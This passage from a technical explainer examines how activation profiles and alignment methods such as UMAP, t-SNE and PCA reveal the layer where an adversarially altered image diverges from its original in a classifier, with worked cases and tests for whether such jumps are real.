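Let u_t be the position the input would take in layer t without alignment. With γ fixed at 1, the cost for that layer is

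(1 − λ) · ½(p_t − u_t)² + λ · ½(p_t − p̄)²

and its gradient is zero at

p_t = (1 − λ) u_t + λ p̄

Averaging this equation over all layers shows that p̄ equals the mean of the u_t, so alignment doesn't change the input's mean position. Between any two layers s and t,

p_t − p_s = (1 − λ)(u_t − u_s)

Every jump therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − λ, or by 10% when λ = 0.1.

Suppose an image and its altered copy both belong at 0 in the first five of ten layers, and the copy belongs at 6 in the last five. The copy's mean is 3, so alignment places it at 0.3 in the early layers and at 5.7 in the late ones. The jump shrinks from 6 to 5.4 but still occurs between layers five and six, where a reader should look for the point of divergence. However, alignment also creates a gap of 0.3 between the two profiles in the early layers, where the network has not yet separated the images. The size of this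 false gap depends on which layers are included. With two layers before the jump and ten after it, the copy's mean would be 5 and the gap would be 0.5.

A penalty between neighbouring layers, as in Dynamic t-SNE, has a more local effect. With the same weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the copy's positions are about 0.05 and 0.50 in the two layers before the jump, and about 5.50 and 5.95 in the two after it. Layers farther away hardly change, but the separation looks a little more gradual than it was.

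The result is different if the program recalculates γ at every step, as Cantareira and Paulovich do. Let g be the gradient of the projection cost. Because γ gives the alignment gradient the same length as g, the total is (1 − λ)g plus a vector of length λ|g|. Its own length is at least

(1 − λ)|g| − λ|g| = (1 − 2λ)|g|

For λ below 0.5, this can be zero only where g is zero, so the fit can settle only where the projection would also settle by itself. In the example, the copy ends at exactly 0 and 6, and the jump keeps its full size. When there are several such points, such as an arrangement and its mirror image, alignment still helps determine which one the fit reaches, but it does not move them.

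For the same reason, alignment cannot correct every wrong order. When λ is below 0.5, the alignment gradient is always too weak to reverse the projection gradient, so every sufficiently small step lowers the projection cost. Alignment therefore cannot make two classes change places if they would have to pass through an arrangement with a higher projection cost. Points on a line easily get stuck this way, so it is important to start all layers from the same positions.

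UMAP departs from this ideal case because it estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen pairs at a time. The estimates keep fluctuating even where the true gradient is zero, so γ doesn't fall to zero and some pull towards the mean remains. In the one-input example, if each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, then in every layer the copy settles on average about 0.11 closer to its mean than it should, and the jump shrinks from 6 to about 5.8.

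The fit also stops after a set number of steps, even if it has not converged. When the copy has to move away from its mean, alignment with λ = 0.1 reduces the net gradient to 0.8 times the projection gradient, so the copy may stop short of its proper position. With a small λ, these losses are modest compared with the distortion that using a line causes anyway.

### Stability against fidelity

Vernier and colleagues compared methods for projecting data that changes over time. Their ten datasets included football statistics, drawings in progress and a network's last hidden layer after each round of training. They fitted t-SNE, UMAP and PCA both separately at each time step and once to all steps together. They measured stability as the correlation between how far a point moves in the data from one step to the next and how far it moves on the map. The table shows averages over the ten datasets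 for two-dimensional maps.

| Method | Correlation of distances | Trustworthiness | Correlation of movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, separate fits | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Dynamic t-SNE | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| t-SNE, one fit | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| UMAP, separate fits | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| UMAP, one fit | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| PCA, separate fits | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| PCA, one fit | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

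With separate t-SNE fits, a point's movement on the map is almost unrelated to its movement in the data. Dynamic t-SNE reflects that movement better, but it is less stable than a single ordinary t-SNE fit and no more trustworthy. On two datasets it showed neither the structure of the data nor any sensible movement, and Vernier and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings. A single fit makes t-SNE and UMAP more stable but considerably less trustworthy. It makes PCA the most stable method in the table, with very little loss of trustworthiness.

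A single PCA fit needs the same units at every step, so it cannot cover a layer of 3,920 units and one of 40. The stability measure has the same limitation, because it subtracts a point's values at one step from those at the next. The general alignment model works for layers of different widths, but Vernier and colleagues did not test it.

Wulms, Buchmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Visual Summaries for Trajectory Collections*, studied the one-dimensional case. They reduced the positions of moving animals to a single order at each moment and drew these orders side by side, much as a profile does with layers. Their data had only two dimensions, so reducing them to one lost far less information than it would for a network layer.

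They modified PCA to prevent the sudden turns described above. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances along the first and second components. If v₂/v₁ is at most a chosen limit σ, the cloud of points is clearly elongated, and the method uses the first component. Otherwise the cloud is nearly round and many directions are almost equally good, so the method turns the line gradually between its directions at the nearest layers before and after where the cloud is elongated. It also flips directions where needed to agree with the previous layer. With σ = 1, it only flips. The four images at the start of this section have a ratio of 0.83, so a limit of 0.5 would trigger the gradual turn.

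The long version of *Stable Visual Summaries for Trajectory Collections* (2019) gives full results for a simulated flock of 400 animals. In the table, "fidelity" is the average rank, by closeness on the line, of an animal's nearest neighbours in the plane, with closer neighbours counting for more. "Stability" is the same kind of average for an animal's neighbours on the line at one moment, ranked by their closeness on the line at the next. Lower is better for both, and a stability of 2.80 means the order did not change. Sammon mapping is a form of least-squares scaling that gives more weight to short distances.

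| Method | Fidelity | Stability, mean | Stability, worst step | Pairs that change order per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 200.59 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 0 |
| t-SNE, random start | 17.47 | 30.39 | 83.19 | 39,301 |
| t-SNE, started from previous step | 67.99 | 8.29 | 36.73 | 793 |
| Sammon mapping, random start | 16.35 | 8.90 | 41.88 | 3,612 |
| Sammon mapping, started from previous step | 16.34 | 8.56 | 30.52 | 699 |
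| PCA, flips only | 17.08 | 9.17 | 33.09 | 753 |
| PCA, gradual turns (σ = 0.40) | 17.30 | 8.58 | 17.72 | 708 |

The flock has about 80,000 pairs of animals. From random starts, t-SNE reversed nearly half of them at each step, as it would if the line came out mirrored half the time. But mirroring doesn't affect the stability score, and t-SNE's score was also by far the worst, so the order must have changed in other ways too. Sammon mapping reversed five times as many pairs from random starts as it did when it started from the previous step, but its mean stability score was only slightly worse. Most of the extra reversals therefore probably came from mirroring, and flipping the line would have undone them.

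Starting t-SNE from the previous step made the order much more stable but worsened the fidelity score from 17 to 68. An animal that moves away from its old neighbours can get stuck behind a group on the line, and the error carries over to the next step. On recordings of 151 fish, this version of t-SNE showed the shoal splitting when it had stayed together. Buchmüller and colleagues had earlier called such errors "phantom splits". In an activation profile, the same error would look like a diverging point.

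Sammon mapping lost no fidelity when it started from the previous step, so stability does not always reduce fidelity. But in one of the fish recordings, starting this way made the worst step less stable than random starts did. Gradual turns had a clearer effect on the worst step, reducing its score from 33 to 18 while fidelity fell by about 1%. The worst step matters for activation profiles because a single bad transition is enough to suggest a diverging point.

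Wulms and colleagues also tried ordering whole clusters first and then the animals within each cluster. This worked well while the clusters stayed the same, but the order changed abruptly whenever an animal joined or left one. Clusters are likely to change often in a network whose layers gradually separate the classes, so the method would be risky for activation profiles.

The line cannot turn gradually between layers of different widths, because a direction among 3,920 units cannot rotate into one among 40. The ratio v₂/v₁ is still useful, because PCA and classical scaling provide it for every layer. If the ratio is close to 1 at a layer where two profiles separate, a small change in the activations may have been enough to turn the line.

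## Reading profiles: two worked cases

Cantareira and colleagues draw a vertical axis for each selected layer and a black line across the axes for each image under study. The result resembles a parallel coordinates plot, a common chart for tables with many columns, except that the axes have no units. Only the points where a line crosses an axis come from the network, and the segments between them just connect one layer's position to the next.

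Separate lines for 2,000 background images would fill the page, so the tool condenses them. It can colour each line by its true or predicted class and bundle lines that share a label and have similar positions on two neighbouring axes. The bundles show where most of a class's lines go, though they make the class look more uniform between the axes than it is. The tool can also draw a histogram along each axis to show how many images lie at each height. Histograms make the black lines easier to follow but don't show which background images moved. If the upper and lower halves of a class swapped places between two layers, its histograms could look the same in both.

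To compare classes, the tool joins all of one class's histograms into a heatmap, which Cantareira and colleagues call a class fingerprint. A narrow bright patch in a layer means most of the class lies close together there, while a wide dim area means the class is spread out. If two classes have bright patches at the same height, the line does not separate them, even if the patches are narrow.

### What a reader can infer

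A profile is informative when compared with the groups around it. If the profile of an altered 0 passes through the band of 0s in one layer and the band of 9s in a later one, the image has moved from one group to the other, at least in this one-dimensional view. Changes in the distance between two profiles show whether they are merging or separating.

Up and down have no meaning on these axes, so a rising line does not indicate a stronger response, a more confident prediction or progress towards the correct answer. The size of a gap can be judged only against the bands on the same axis, and only roughly, because UMAP does not reliably preserve the width of a group.

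The horizontal spacing can also mislead. The axes are evenly spaced, but one neighboring pair may be consecutive layers and another may have eight layers between them. If the difference between two images grows a little in each of those eight layers, the drawing shows one large jump.

Finally, an image that lies among the 9s on the line may have activations unlike those of a typical 9 in that layer. For example, UMAP could place the altered cat image that Park and colleagues examined among the dogs if its nearest neighbours in the background were dogs, even though its activations differ from those of most dogs.

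### Clusters instead of positions

*Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows* (Halnaut, Giot and colleagues, 2020) also uses one vertical axis per layer, but groups the images before drawing anything. The method works backwards from the network's output to estimate how much each unit contributed to it. Two images count as similar in a layer if their contribution patterns have high cosine similarity. The program links each image to its most similar ones, up to 1,000 in a set of 10,000 images with ten classes. A clustering algorithm then simulates random walks along these links to find groups of images that the walks tend to stay within.

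Each group becomes a box on the layer's axis, with a height proportional to its number of images. Coloured bands join the boxes of successive layers, and each band represents all the images of one class that go from one box to another. The last two axes show the predicted and true classes, so errors appear as bands that end in the wrong box.

The program orders the boxes to reduce crossings between bands. Cantareira and colleagues call the boxes' positions arbitrary, which slightly overstates the case, since boxes that exchange many images tend to end up at similar heights. But the distance between two boxes on an axis does not show how different their images are. The bands also don't show individual images, a choice Halnaut and colleagues made deliberately so that they could show large datasets. The drawing could show only whether an image and its altered copy were in the same box. The copy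 might move to a different box after a tiny change yet stay in the same one after a large change.

The clustering makes mistakes of its own. In the last layer of their digit network, the boxes did not match the network's predictions, although nearly all of the predictions were correct. Halnaut and colleagues attribute such results to their choice of similarity and clustering method. The method also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of images. On 51 machines with 2.7 terabytes of memory in total, the main processing took about 66 minutes for the small digit network and 26 hours for a version of VGG16 with 21 displayed layers. LaBRI, their laboratory in Bordeaux, lists a later paper that uses fractal curves to analyse how networks classify samples across layers.

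The cluster display is better suited to questions about whole classes. Halnaut and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 60,000 MNIST digits and tested it on another 10,000, where it was 98.5% accurate. The 1s and 7s formed their own groups early. The second convolutional layer helped separate the 0s from the 6s, but the 4s and 9s mostly stayed together until the first fully connected layer, and a few remained mixed even there.

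Halnaut and colleagues then drew VGG16 with weights learned from ImageNet photographs and only the last layer trained on digits. Its first convolutional layers already separated most of the digits, except for the pairs 3 and 5, 4 and 9, and 0 and 6. In the middle of the network, the grouping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. They suggest that some of these middle layers contribute little to recognising digits.

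### A 0 that the network reads as a 9

The first network that Cantareira and colleagues studied is very small, with four convolutional layers of 4, 8, 16 and 32 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. After ten passes through the training data, it classified 99% of both the training and the test images correctly. They projected 2,000 random training images in all five layers, using the output layer's values before the final step that turns them into probabilities.

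Many of the 1s already lie close together in the second convolutional layer, while the 4s and 9s don't separate properly until the fourth. Halnaut and colleagues found the same order, although they used a different network and compared contributions rather than activations. This agreement suggests that the line shows real differences in how early the classes separate.

To alter the images, Cantareira and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard attack by someone with full access to the network. In its most common form, the attack repeats the step

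x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(g_t) )

where x_t is the altered image after t steps and g_t contains, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's error would grow if that pixel became brighter. Each step therefore changes every pixel by a small amount α in the harmful direction. The clip function then pulls back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value.

The attack ran for 100 steps with ε set to 0.3 and α to 0.075. A pixel can reach the limit ε in four steps of size α, so the attack has many steps left to revise its changes. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.3 can turn a black pixel dark grey. The network correctly classified only 1.6% of the 2,000 altered images, or about 32.

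Cantareira and colleagues show the profiles of an image of a 0 and an altered copy that the network reads as a 9. The two lines stay fairly close through the second convolutional layer and are far apart by the third, so the diverging point is between those two layers. In the fourth, the copy lies among the 9s.

This drawing shows only the 0s and 9s of the background. The 4s and 9s are not yet properly separated in the third layer, so a position near the 9s there may also be near the 4s. The drawing supports the claim that the copy is no longer among the 0s by this layer, but it cannot show whether the copy resembles a 9 more than a 4. That distinction becomes possible only in the fourth layer.

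### From the layer to its units

In a network this small, the user can look at every unit on both sides of the diverging point. For each unit, the tool shows the activation maps for the original and the copy, and the difference between them. It also reduces each map to its strongest value. To show what a unit responds to, the tool starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. The resulting image often contains the kind of pattern the unit detects.

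In the second layer, only one of the eight units has a clearly different maximum for the two images. In the third layer, many of the 16 do. Responses to the original are stronger at the lower left, while responses to the copy are stronger at the centre right. Units 0 and 13, which respond to curves like the lower left side of a 0, respond less to the copy. Other units that respond to vertical branching strokes on the right, as in a 9, respond more to it.

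Many of these differences could be irrelevant to the classification, so Cantareira and colleagues compared them with the differences between ordinary 0s and 9s. For unit k, they considered two numbers:

a_k(original) − a_k(copy)

mean of a_k over the 0s − mean of a_k over the 9s

If both are clearly positive, the unit normally responds more to 0s than to 9s, and the attack has weakened its response. If both are clearly negative, the attack has strengthened a response typical of 9s. Cantareira and colleagues identified four units in which the change matched the class difference: 0, 11, 13 and 14. None of these is among the units with the highest mean activation for either class, so they seem to detect secondary patterns. Units 5, 6 and 7 also changed greatly, but their changes did not match the class difference.

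This is a sensible way to narrow down the list, but it gives only weak evidence that the four units caused the error. If the signs of the changes were random, about eight of the 16 units would still agree with the class difference. Cantareira and colleagues looked for large agreement, but they don't state how large it had to be. They also acknowledge that a unit with a large difference may not be responsible for the classification. A direct test would be to restore the four units' original activations and run the rest of the network. If the answer changed back to 0, these units would clearly matter.

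The concern dates from the first version of *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which includes an example where selecting units by their activation is misleading about which ones are critical. AEVis applies the paper's remedy, which is to look for the smallest set of units that preserves the prediction by itself.

### A panda that the network reads as a kelpie

The second network, MobileNet V2, has 157 layers and about 3.5 million parameters. It classifies the original image as a giant panda with 93% confidence. After 200 steps of the same attack, it classifies the altered copy as a kelpie with 99% confidence.

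Cantareira and colleagues began with 11 axes because 157 would not fit in one drawing. Ten represent the "add" layers, each of which ends a block of layers by adding the block's result to its input, and the eleventh represents the last hidden layer. Histograms show the background's five animal classes.

The two profiles are very similar through the first half of the network. They separate suddenly between the layers named block_14_add and block_15_add. The structure of the network helps to locate the cause. If h is the output of block 14 for the original and h′ is the output for the copy, block 15 computes

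h + F(h) and h′ + F(h′)

where F stands for the layers inside the block. The difference between the two results is

(h′ − h) + (F(h′) − F(h))

The first term was already present at the end of block 14, where the profiles were close. So if the new separation is real, it must come from the layers inside block 15.

Cantareira and colleagues then drew all the layers in that block, including the ones that only rescale activations or set negative values to zero. The profiles are clearly separate at block_15_project, near the end of the block. The method's main practical attraction is that two drawings were enough to narrow 157 layers down to one.

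The analysis of this layer is less conclusive. The layer's outputs can be negative, so Cantareira and colleagues added up the absolute values in each unit's map. The same units have the highest totals for both images, and the changes occur among units with mid-range totals. They picked the 20 units with the largest differences, many of which differ at the centre of the picture. From these they chose four that also have high totals. Units 34 and 143 respond more strongly to the original, and units 89 and 152 to the copy.

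Cantareira and colleagues chose strong units because they expected large outputs to be the most likely to affect the classification, but they note that such units may not affect it. They also did not repeat the comparison with class means that they had used for the digits. The tool generates images of the patterns that excite the four units, but the researchers do not identify any of the patterns or explain why those patterns would make a panda look like a kelpie.

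In the second version of *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, an expert in adversarial attacks analysed the altered panda image that a different network had labelled a guenon monkey. He started from a unit that had detected the panda's ear in the original but not in the copy. AEVis estimated which earlier units had contributed to the missing response, which led him to a unit that detects edges between black and white. He found the same unit when he started from two later layers. On the monkey side, he traced the error to a small patch of noise that a unit had responded to as if it were an eye. His explanation is also partly speculative, but it is specific enough to test by changing those units.

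The size of the attack on the panda is uncertain. Cantareira and colleagues again give ε as 0.3, but not the range of the pixel values. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, limited the change to 8/255 for small photographs, or 8 steps on the usual scale of brightness from 0 to 255. If 0.3 is also a limit on each pixel, it could correspond to very different changes:

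| Range of pixel values | Largest change, in steps of brightness | Compared with 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 76.5 | nearly 10 times as large |
| −1 to 1 | 38 | nearly 5 times as large |
| 0 to 255 | 0.3 | less than a twentieth |

The profiles stay close together through half of the network, which would be remarkable if the attack changed the pixels by 76 steps but unsurprising if it changed them by 0.3 steps. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers would erase the 0.3-step attack.

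### How far the two cases generalise

Cantareira and colleagues report the same behaviour in all their experiments. The first layers may respond somewhat differently to an image and its copy because low-level units detect the noise. The two look fairly similar in the middle layers and then suddenly separate. However, the preprint does not give the number of experiments and shows only two pairs of images. The attack on the digits produced nearly 2,000 misclassified images, so they could easily have reported how many pairs separated at each layer.

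Some separation is inevitable, but whether it is sudden is an open question. Before the second version of AEVis, an expert consulted by its developers wanted to know whether there were critical diverging points or the differences accumulated gradually from layer to layer. The panda and monkey case looks more like gradual accumulation. The paths of the panda and its copy began to separate at one layer, and the gap became large at a later one. The copy's path moved gradually towards the monkey's and joined it near the end.

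Cao and colleagues also looked for this pattern in many more images. To pass their test, an altered image had to move from its original class towards the wrong class in each of the last eight layers and be farthest along at the end. If movements in either direction were equally likely and independent, fewer than 1 in 250 comparisons would pass. About 4% passed when they tested ten images from each of 100 classes, and the highest share in any of the ten classes they tested separately was about 13%. The pattern is therefore more common than chance would suggest, but most altered images do not move so steadily. Images that separate suddenly and images with no clear pattern would both fail, so this test can't be used to tell them apart.

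Better evidence for late, sharp changes comes from Valentim and colleagues. They attacked thousands of photographs in each of ten samples from CIFAR-10 and projected the activations of many layers with t-SNE. They counted a photograph and its altered copy as overlapping if the copy was closer to the original than any unaltered image of another class was. In both networks they studied, nearly all pairs overlap in the first layers and almost none at the end. Under an attack that limits the overall Euclidean size of the change, the share of overlapping pairs in the larger network falls below 0.4 at the 23rd of 28 convolutional layers and stays below that level. In the smaller network, the share falls below 0.4 only at the last of ten.

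The threshold probably makes the change look sharper than it is. Even if the distance between an image and its copy grows steadily, the pair switches from overlapping to not overlapping at a single layer, and many pairs may switch at about the same depth. The maps were also two-dimensional and not aligned between layers.

One result appears to have two diverging points instead of one. When Valentim and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, the overlap in the smaller network fell considerably in an early layer, returned almost to 1 a few layers later, and then fell to zero. The network may have removed much of the disturbance before it grew again, or t-SNE may have exaggerated the early difference. In an activation profile, such images would separate, come together and separate again. Only the last separation would lead to the error, so a reader who stopped at the first gap would examine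 the wrong layer.

The claim that altered images end up near the wrong class has broader support. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the representations of altered ImageNet photographs with those of real ones. Many altered images are far from their original class, and the great majority are closer to the wrong class than the two classes are to each other on average. The second comparison is a fairly lenient test, since an image halfway between the classes would usually pass it.

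The choice of attack can also affect where an altered image lands. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) uses UMAP to map the next-to-last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Two attacks moved airplane images to opposite ends of the ship group, and another attack put many images in an area with few ordinary ones. Cantareira and colleagues used only one attack and note that others might have their own properties.

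The paper presents the tool as a quick way to find the parts of a network that an attack exploits. The design process included discussing the tasks with a machine-learning expert, but the paper doesn't report a user study. AEVis had only one expert user in its second evaluation, but he at least chose the images and carried out the analysis himself. No one has measured how often readers of activation profiles find the right layer, or how often they see a diverging point that isn't there.

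## Testing whether a jump is real

Cantareira and colleagues judge diverging points by eye and give no numerical definition, so two readers could disagree about whether a profile contains one. Measuring the jump lets a user compare it with jumps from other images, layers and runs of the software.

### Measuring the gap

Let x be an image and x′ its altered copy. For each selected layer i, divide the distance between them on the line by the spread of the background:

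G_i = |p_i(x) − p_i(x′)| / s_i

where s_i is the average distance on that line between two randomly chosen background images. A gap of 1 means that the image and its copy are as far apart as two unrelated images typically are. The change from one selected layer to the next is

J_i = G_(i+1) − G_i

and the step with the largest J_i is the candidate for a diverging point. Dividing this J_i by the sum of all the increases shows how concentrated the separation is. If the gaps at six layers are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15, the third step accounts for 0.90 of a total rise of 1.10, or 82%. Five equal steps would account for 20% each.

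The gap can also rise because the spread falls. If the image and its copy stay 2 apart while the spread shrinks from 4 to 2, G doubles from 0.5 to 1, so it helps to check both the distance and the spread.

J_i can also be large in late layers simply because differences multiply. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a bound for networks whose units turn negative sums into zero:

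‖δ_i‖ ≤ σ_i · ‖δ_(i−1)‖

Here δ_i is the difference between the activations for the two inputs in layer i, and σ_i is the largest factor by which that layer's weights can stretch any vector. Suppose each of ten layers doubles the difference relative to the background, from 0.001 at the start to 1.024 at the end. The last layer adds half of the final difference, and the last three add 88%. The two profiles would seem to match in the early layers and split in the last few, even though every layer doubled the difference.

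The ratio G_(i+1)/G_i would be 2 at every step, so the rise would be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. J_i shows where the two profiles visibly separate, while the ratio shows which layers amplify the difference unusually strongly. The ratio is unreliable when G_i is close to zero, because a tiny error in position can then change it greatly.

### How a steady drift becomes a jump

UMAP can turn a steady drift into a jump because it places each image according to its nearest neighbours. Suppose class A is at 0 on a line and class B is at 10, and an image has 15 nearest neighbours, UMAP's default. Nine of them belong to A in one layer and six in the next, with the rest belonging to B. As few as three neighbours may have changed, and the average position of all 15 moves only from 4 to 6.

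UMAP does not put the image at this average, though. If every link has a weight of 1 and a = b = 1, the attraction part of its loss for an image at position y is

9 · log(1 + y²) + 6 · log(1 + (10 − y)²)

This is about 49 in the middle, at y = 5, and has two minima, 27.7 at y = 0.07 and 41.4 close to B. With the numbers of neighbours reversed, the lowest point is at y = 9.93. The image therefore crosses almost the whole line, although only a fifth of its neighbours changed. The calculation leaves out the repulsion from other images, but if the two classes have similar sizes and widths, the repulsion is about the same on both sides and doesn't affect which side is better.

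The layer where the jump appears also depends on how the fit starts. If the program finds the lowest loss, the image leaves A when the number of its 15 neighbours in A falls from eight to seven. An image that UMAP inserts after the fit also leaves then, because it starts from the weighted average of its neighbours. But if the image starts from its previous position and moves smoothly, it stays near A until only two of its neighbours are in A. UMAP's random steps could make it leave at any count between seven and two.

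Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) demonstrated the same effect with t-SNE in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They drew 500 points from two overlapping clusters and moved an extra point in a straight line from one centre to the other. t-SNE placed the extra point with one cluster when it had covered 47% of the distance, and with the other at 48%. The loss had two separate minima, and which one was lower changed between those positions. They report similar discontinuities for UMAP. PCA does not have this problem, because projecting onto a fixed direction turns a small movement in the data into a small movement on the line. The paper's maps had two dimensions, but the formula above shows that such jumps can also happen in one.

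Skipped layers can also make gradual growth look like one jump, even if the projection is accurate. To correct for this, the user can divide J_i by the number of layers between the axes, or draw axes for the skipped layers. Skipped layers don't fully explain the panda's jump, because it lies between the ends of two consecutive blocks, though each block contains several layers.

Residual connections, which add a block's input h to the output F(h) of the layers inside it, can create a temporary jump. Suppose an image and its copy are 1 apart in h, while unrelated images are 10 apart, so the gap is 1/10 = 0.1. In F(h), both distances are 1, so the gap rises to 1. In the sum h + F(h), the image and its copy are at most 2 apart and unrelated images are still about 10 apart, so the gap falls to about 0.2 or less.

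This can also move a jump to another layer. If a later layer discards most of what distinguishes unrelated images, leaving them only 2 apart, a remaining difference of 2 gives a gap of 1. The jump then appears in a layer that did not create the difference. In the panda case, the profiles were separated both inside block 15 and after the addition, so the separation was not confined to the inner branch.

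### Comparing with the distance in the layer

The first check is to compute the same gap without a projection:

R_i = dissimilarity of x and x′ in layer i / average dissimilarity of two background images in layer i

R_i has the same scale as G_i. The table uses the gaps from the earlier example and adds invented values for R_i.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Share of largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
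| G, on the line | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 82% |
| R, in the layer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 25% |

Here the images separate steadily across the layers, and the projection creates the jump. If R_i also rose sharply between layers 3 and 4, the jump on the line would reflect a real change in distance.

R_i does not show which class an image is approaching, so the user should also compare the image's neighbours in successive layers. If N_i is the set of the image's 15 nearest background images in layer i, the overlap is the number of images in both N_i and N_(i+1), divided by 15. In the example with classes A and B, the overlap could be as high as 12/15. An image that keeps most of its neighbours but crosses the whole line has probably moved because of the projection.

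### Repeating the projection

If the jump passes this check, the user should repeat the projection with different random seeds, for instance 20 times, and record which step has the largest J_i each time. A jump that changes layers from run to run is an artefact of the fit. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the jump is real, because every run may place the image with whichever class has the most neighbours and produce the same false jump.

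Seeds matter most when the inputs are about equally far apart. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that small changes to 200 equidistant points can produce completely different UMAP maps. The changes were chosen deliberately, so they show how bad the problem can get rather than what usually happens. In another test, adding several outliers to 1,000 points from two clusters considerably changed the clusters' shapes in UMAP's map. A few unusual background images might therefore affect a profile.

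Drawing new background samples is one way to test whether a jump is real. Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues did this for estimates of intrinsic dimension in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality* (2024). They repeated each estimate on 100 random samples, each containing 80% of their 10,000 images, and found that the estimates varied much less between samples than between layers. The same procedure works for J_i, though it can't reveal classes missing from the collection.

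Disturbing only the image under study also helps. Liu, Ma and Zhong propose a perturbation score that measures how far a point moves on the map when its original data change moderately and all other points stay fixed. They tested it on photographs of textures that t-SNE had placed inside clusters of ordinary objects such as deer and trucks. The score's area under the curve averaged 0.75 over three clusters, where 1 would mean it separated misplaced images from the others perfectly and 0.5 would be no better than chance. It is therefore a useful warning but misses some errors. If an image has a high score on either side of a jump in its activation profile, a very small change in its activations may have caused the jump.

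### Harmless changes and other pairs

Some layers may amplify any change to the input, whether or not it leads to an error. To test this, the user can add noise of the same size as the attack to the original image. One way to make this noise is to shuffle the attack's changes among the pixels and give each a random sign. This preserves the largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean size, except where pixels would go outside the allowed range. The network should still classify the noisy copies correctly. If the attack were no different from noise in this respect, its largest J_i would exceed those of all 99 noisy copies with a probability of 1%.

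The test's result depends on which changes are treated as harmless. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector for adversarial images from the growth of differences between layers and the instability of the output. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless changes. When they set the threshold using only random noise, the detector flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. When they used noise, cropping and mirroring together, it flagged close to 5% of each. Noise of the same size as the attack is the right comparison for testing whether the attack's direction matters, but it does not represent every ordinary change to an image.

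The next check is to repeat the measurement on many pairs and count how often the largest jump falls at each step. The digit network has five selected layers, and so four steps. If each step were equally likely, two pairs would have their largest jump at the same step a quarter of the time. If 60% of 200 pairs have their largest jump at the same step, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

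### A change-point test

A change-point test asks whether a series of numbers has two levels with a sudden change between them. For gaps G_1, ..., G_t with mean m, split the series after layer k and let m₁ and m₂ be the means before and after the split. The share of the variation that the best split explains is

T = max over k of [ (k(t − k)/t) · (m₂ − m₁)² ] / Σ_i (G_i − m)²

A perfect step gives T = 1, but a high T doesn't prove there is a step, since twelve gaps that rise by equal amounts give T = 0.76. Comparing T with the share that a straight line explains helps distinguish a step from a steady rise. For the six gaps on the line in the table, a step explains 99% and a straight line 84%. For the distances in the layer, a step explains 81% and a straight line more than 99%. This comparison slightly favors the step because the user can choose where to put it. Repeating the test on the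 logarithms of the gaps shows whether a constant ratio between successive gaps fits better than either.

A common way to judge T is to shuffle the values many times and count how often T comes out at least as large. With only a dozen layers, this test has little power, especially for late jumps. Suppose only the last of twelve gaps is high. The high value is first or last in two of its twelve possible positions, so a result at least this strong occurs by chance 17% of the time, however large the jump is. If the last two gaps are high, the figure is 3%.

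Shuffling also assumes that the order would be random without a jump. This is unrealistic because each layer starts from the output of the one before it, so even a smooth rise would look significant. A better reference is the distribution of T for noisy copies of the same image, or for many attacked images, with each pair counting as one observation.

### Swapping activations

All of these checks compare positions or distances, so they cannot show that a separation causes the wrong answer. To test for a cause, the user has to change the activations and run the rest of the network. But the obvious experiment, replacing a layer's whole output, does not work. In a sequential network, split the computation at any layer:

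g(x) = g_B(g_A(x))

where g_A covers the layers up to that point and g_B covers the rest. Replacing g_A(x) with g_A(x′) gives g_B(g_A(x′)), which is exactly g(x′). The network then gives the wrong answer whichever layer the user chooses, including one where the profiles almost coincide, so the experiment cannot locate the cause.

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, took images that the network classified correctly and replaced only some of a layer's maps with those from the altered versions. In the first convolutional layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing three particular maps out of 16 lowered accuracy by 98%, while most other sets of three had little effect. The same maps mattered most under different types of attack, and maps with larger weights tended to be more vulnerable.

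The diverging point shows where the difference between the two images' activations becomes large, which can be long after the decisive information has entered the network. A few maps in the first layer can carry enough of the attack to change the answer, even if the layer's overall response to the two images is still similar.

For the digits, the user could restore the original activations of units 0, 11, 13 and 14 in the altered copy to test whether the error depends on them. The user could also copy the altered activations of these units into the original to test whether they are enough to cause the error. Either result can be compared with results from random sets of four units, since changing any four may have some effect.

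In a network with residual connections, the user can also swap one branch. Let h and h′ again be block 14's outputs for the original panda and its copy. The rest of the network can then process two mixtures:

h + F(h′) and h′ + F(h)

If the first mixture produces "kelpie" and the second "panda", the error depends on the difference in the inner branch of block 15 rather than the difference that bypasses it. Earlier layers would still be partly responsible, because F(h′) differs from F(h) only if h′ already differs from h. The mixtures may be unlike anything the network normally processes, so a failure could occur just because the two parts don't fit together. Swapping in the branch from a noisy but correctly classified copy would test for this.

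### Do adversarial differences grow gradually or suddenly?

Early direct measurements suggested gradual growth. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao and colleagues divided the size of the difference in each layer by the size of the original activations:

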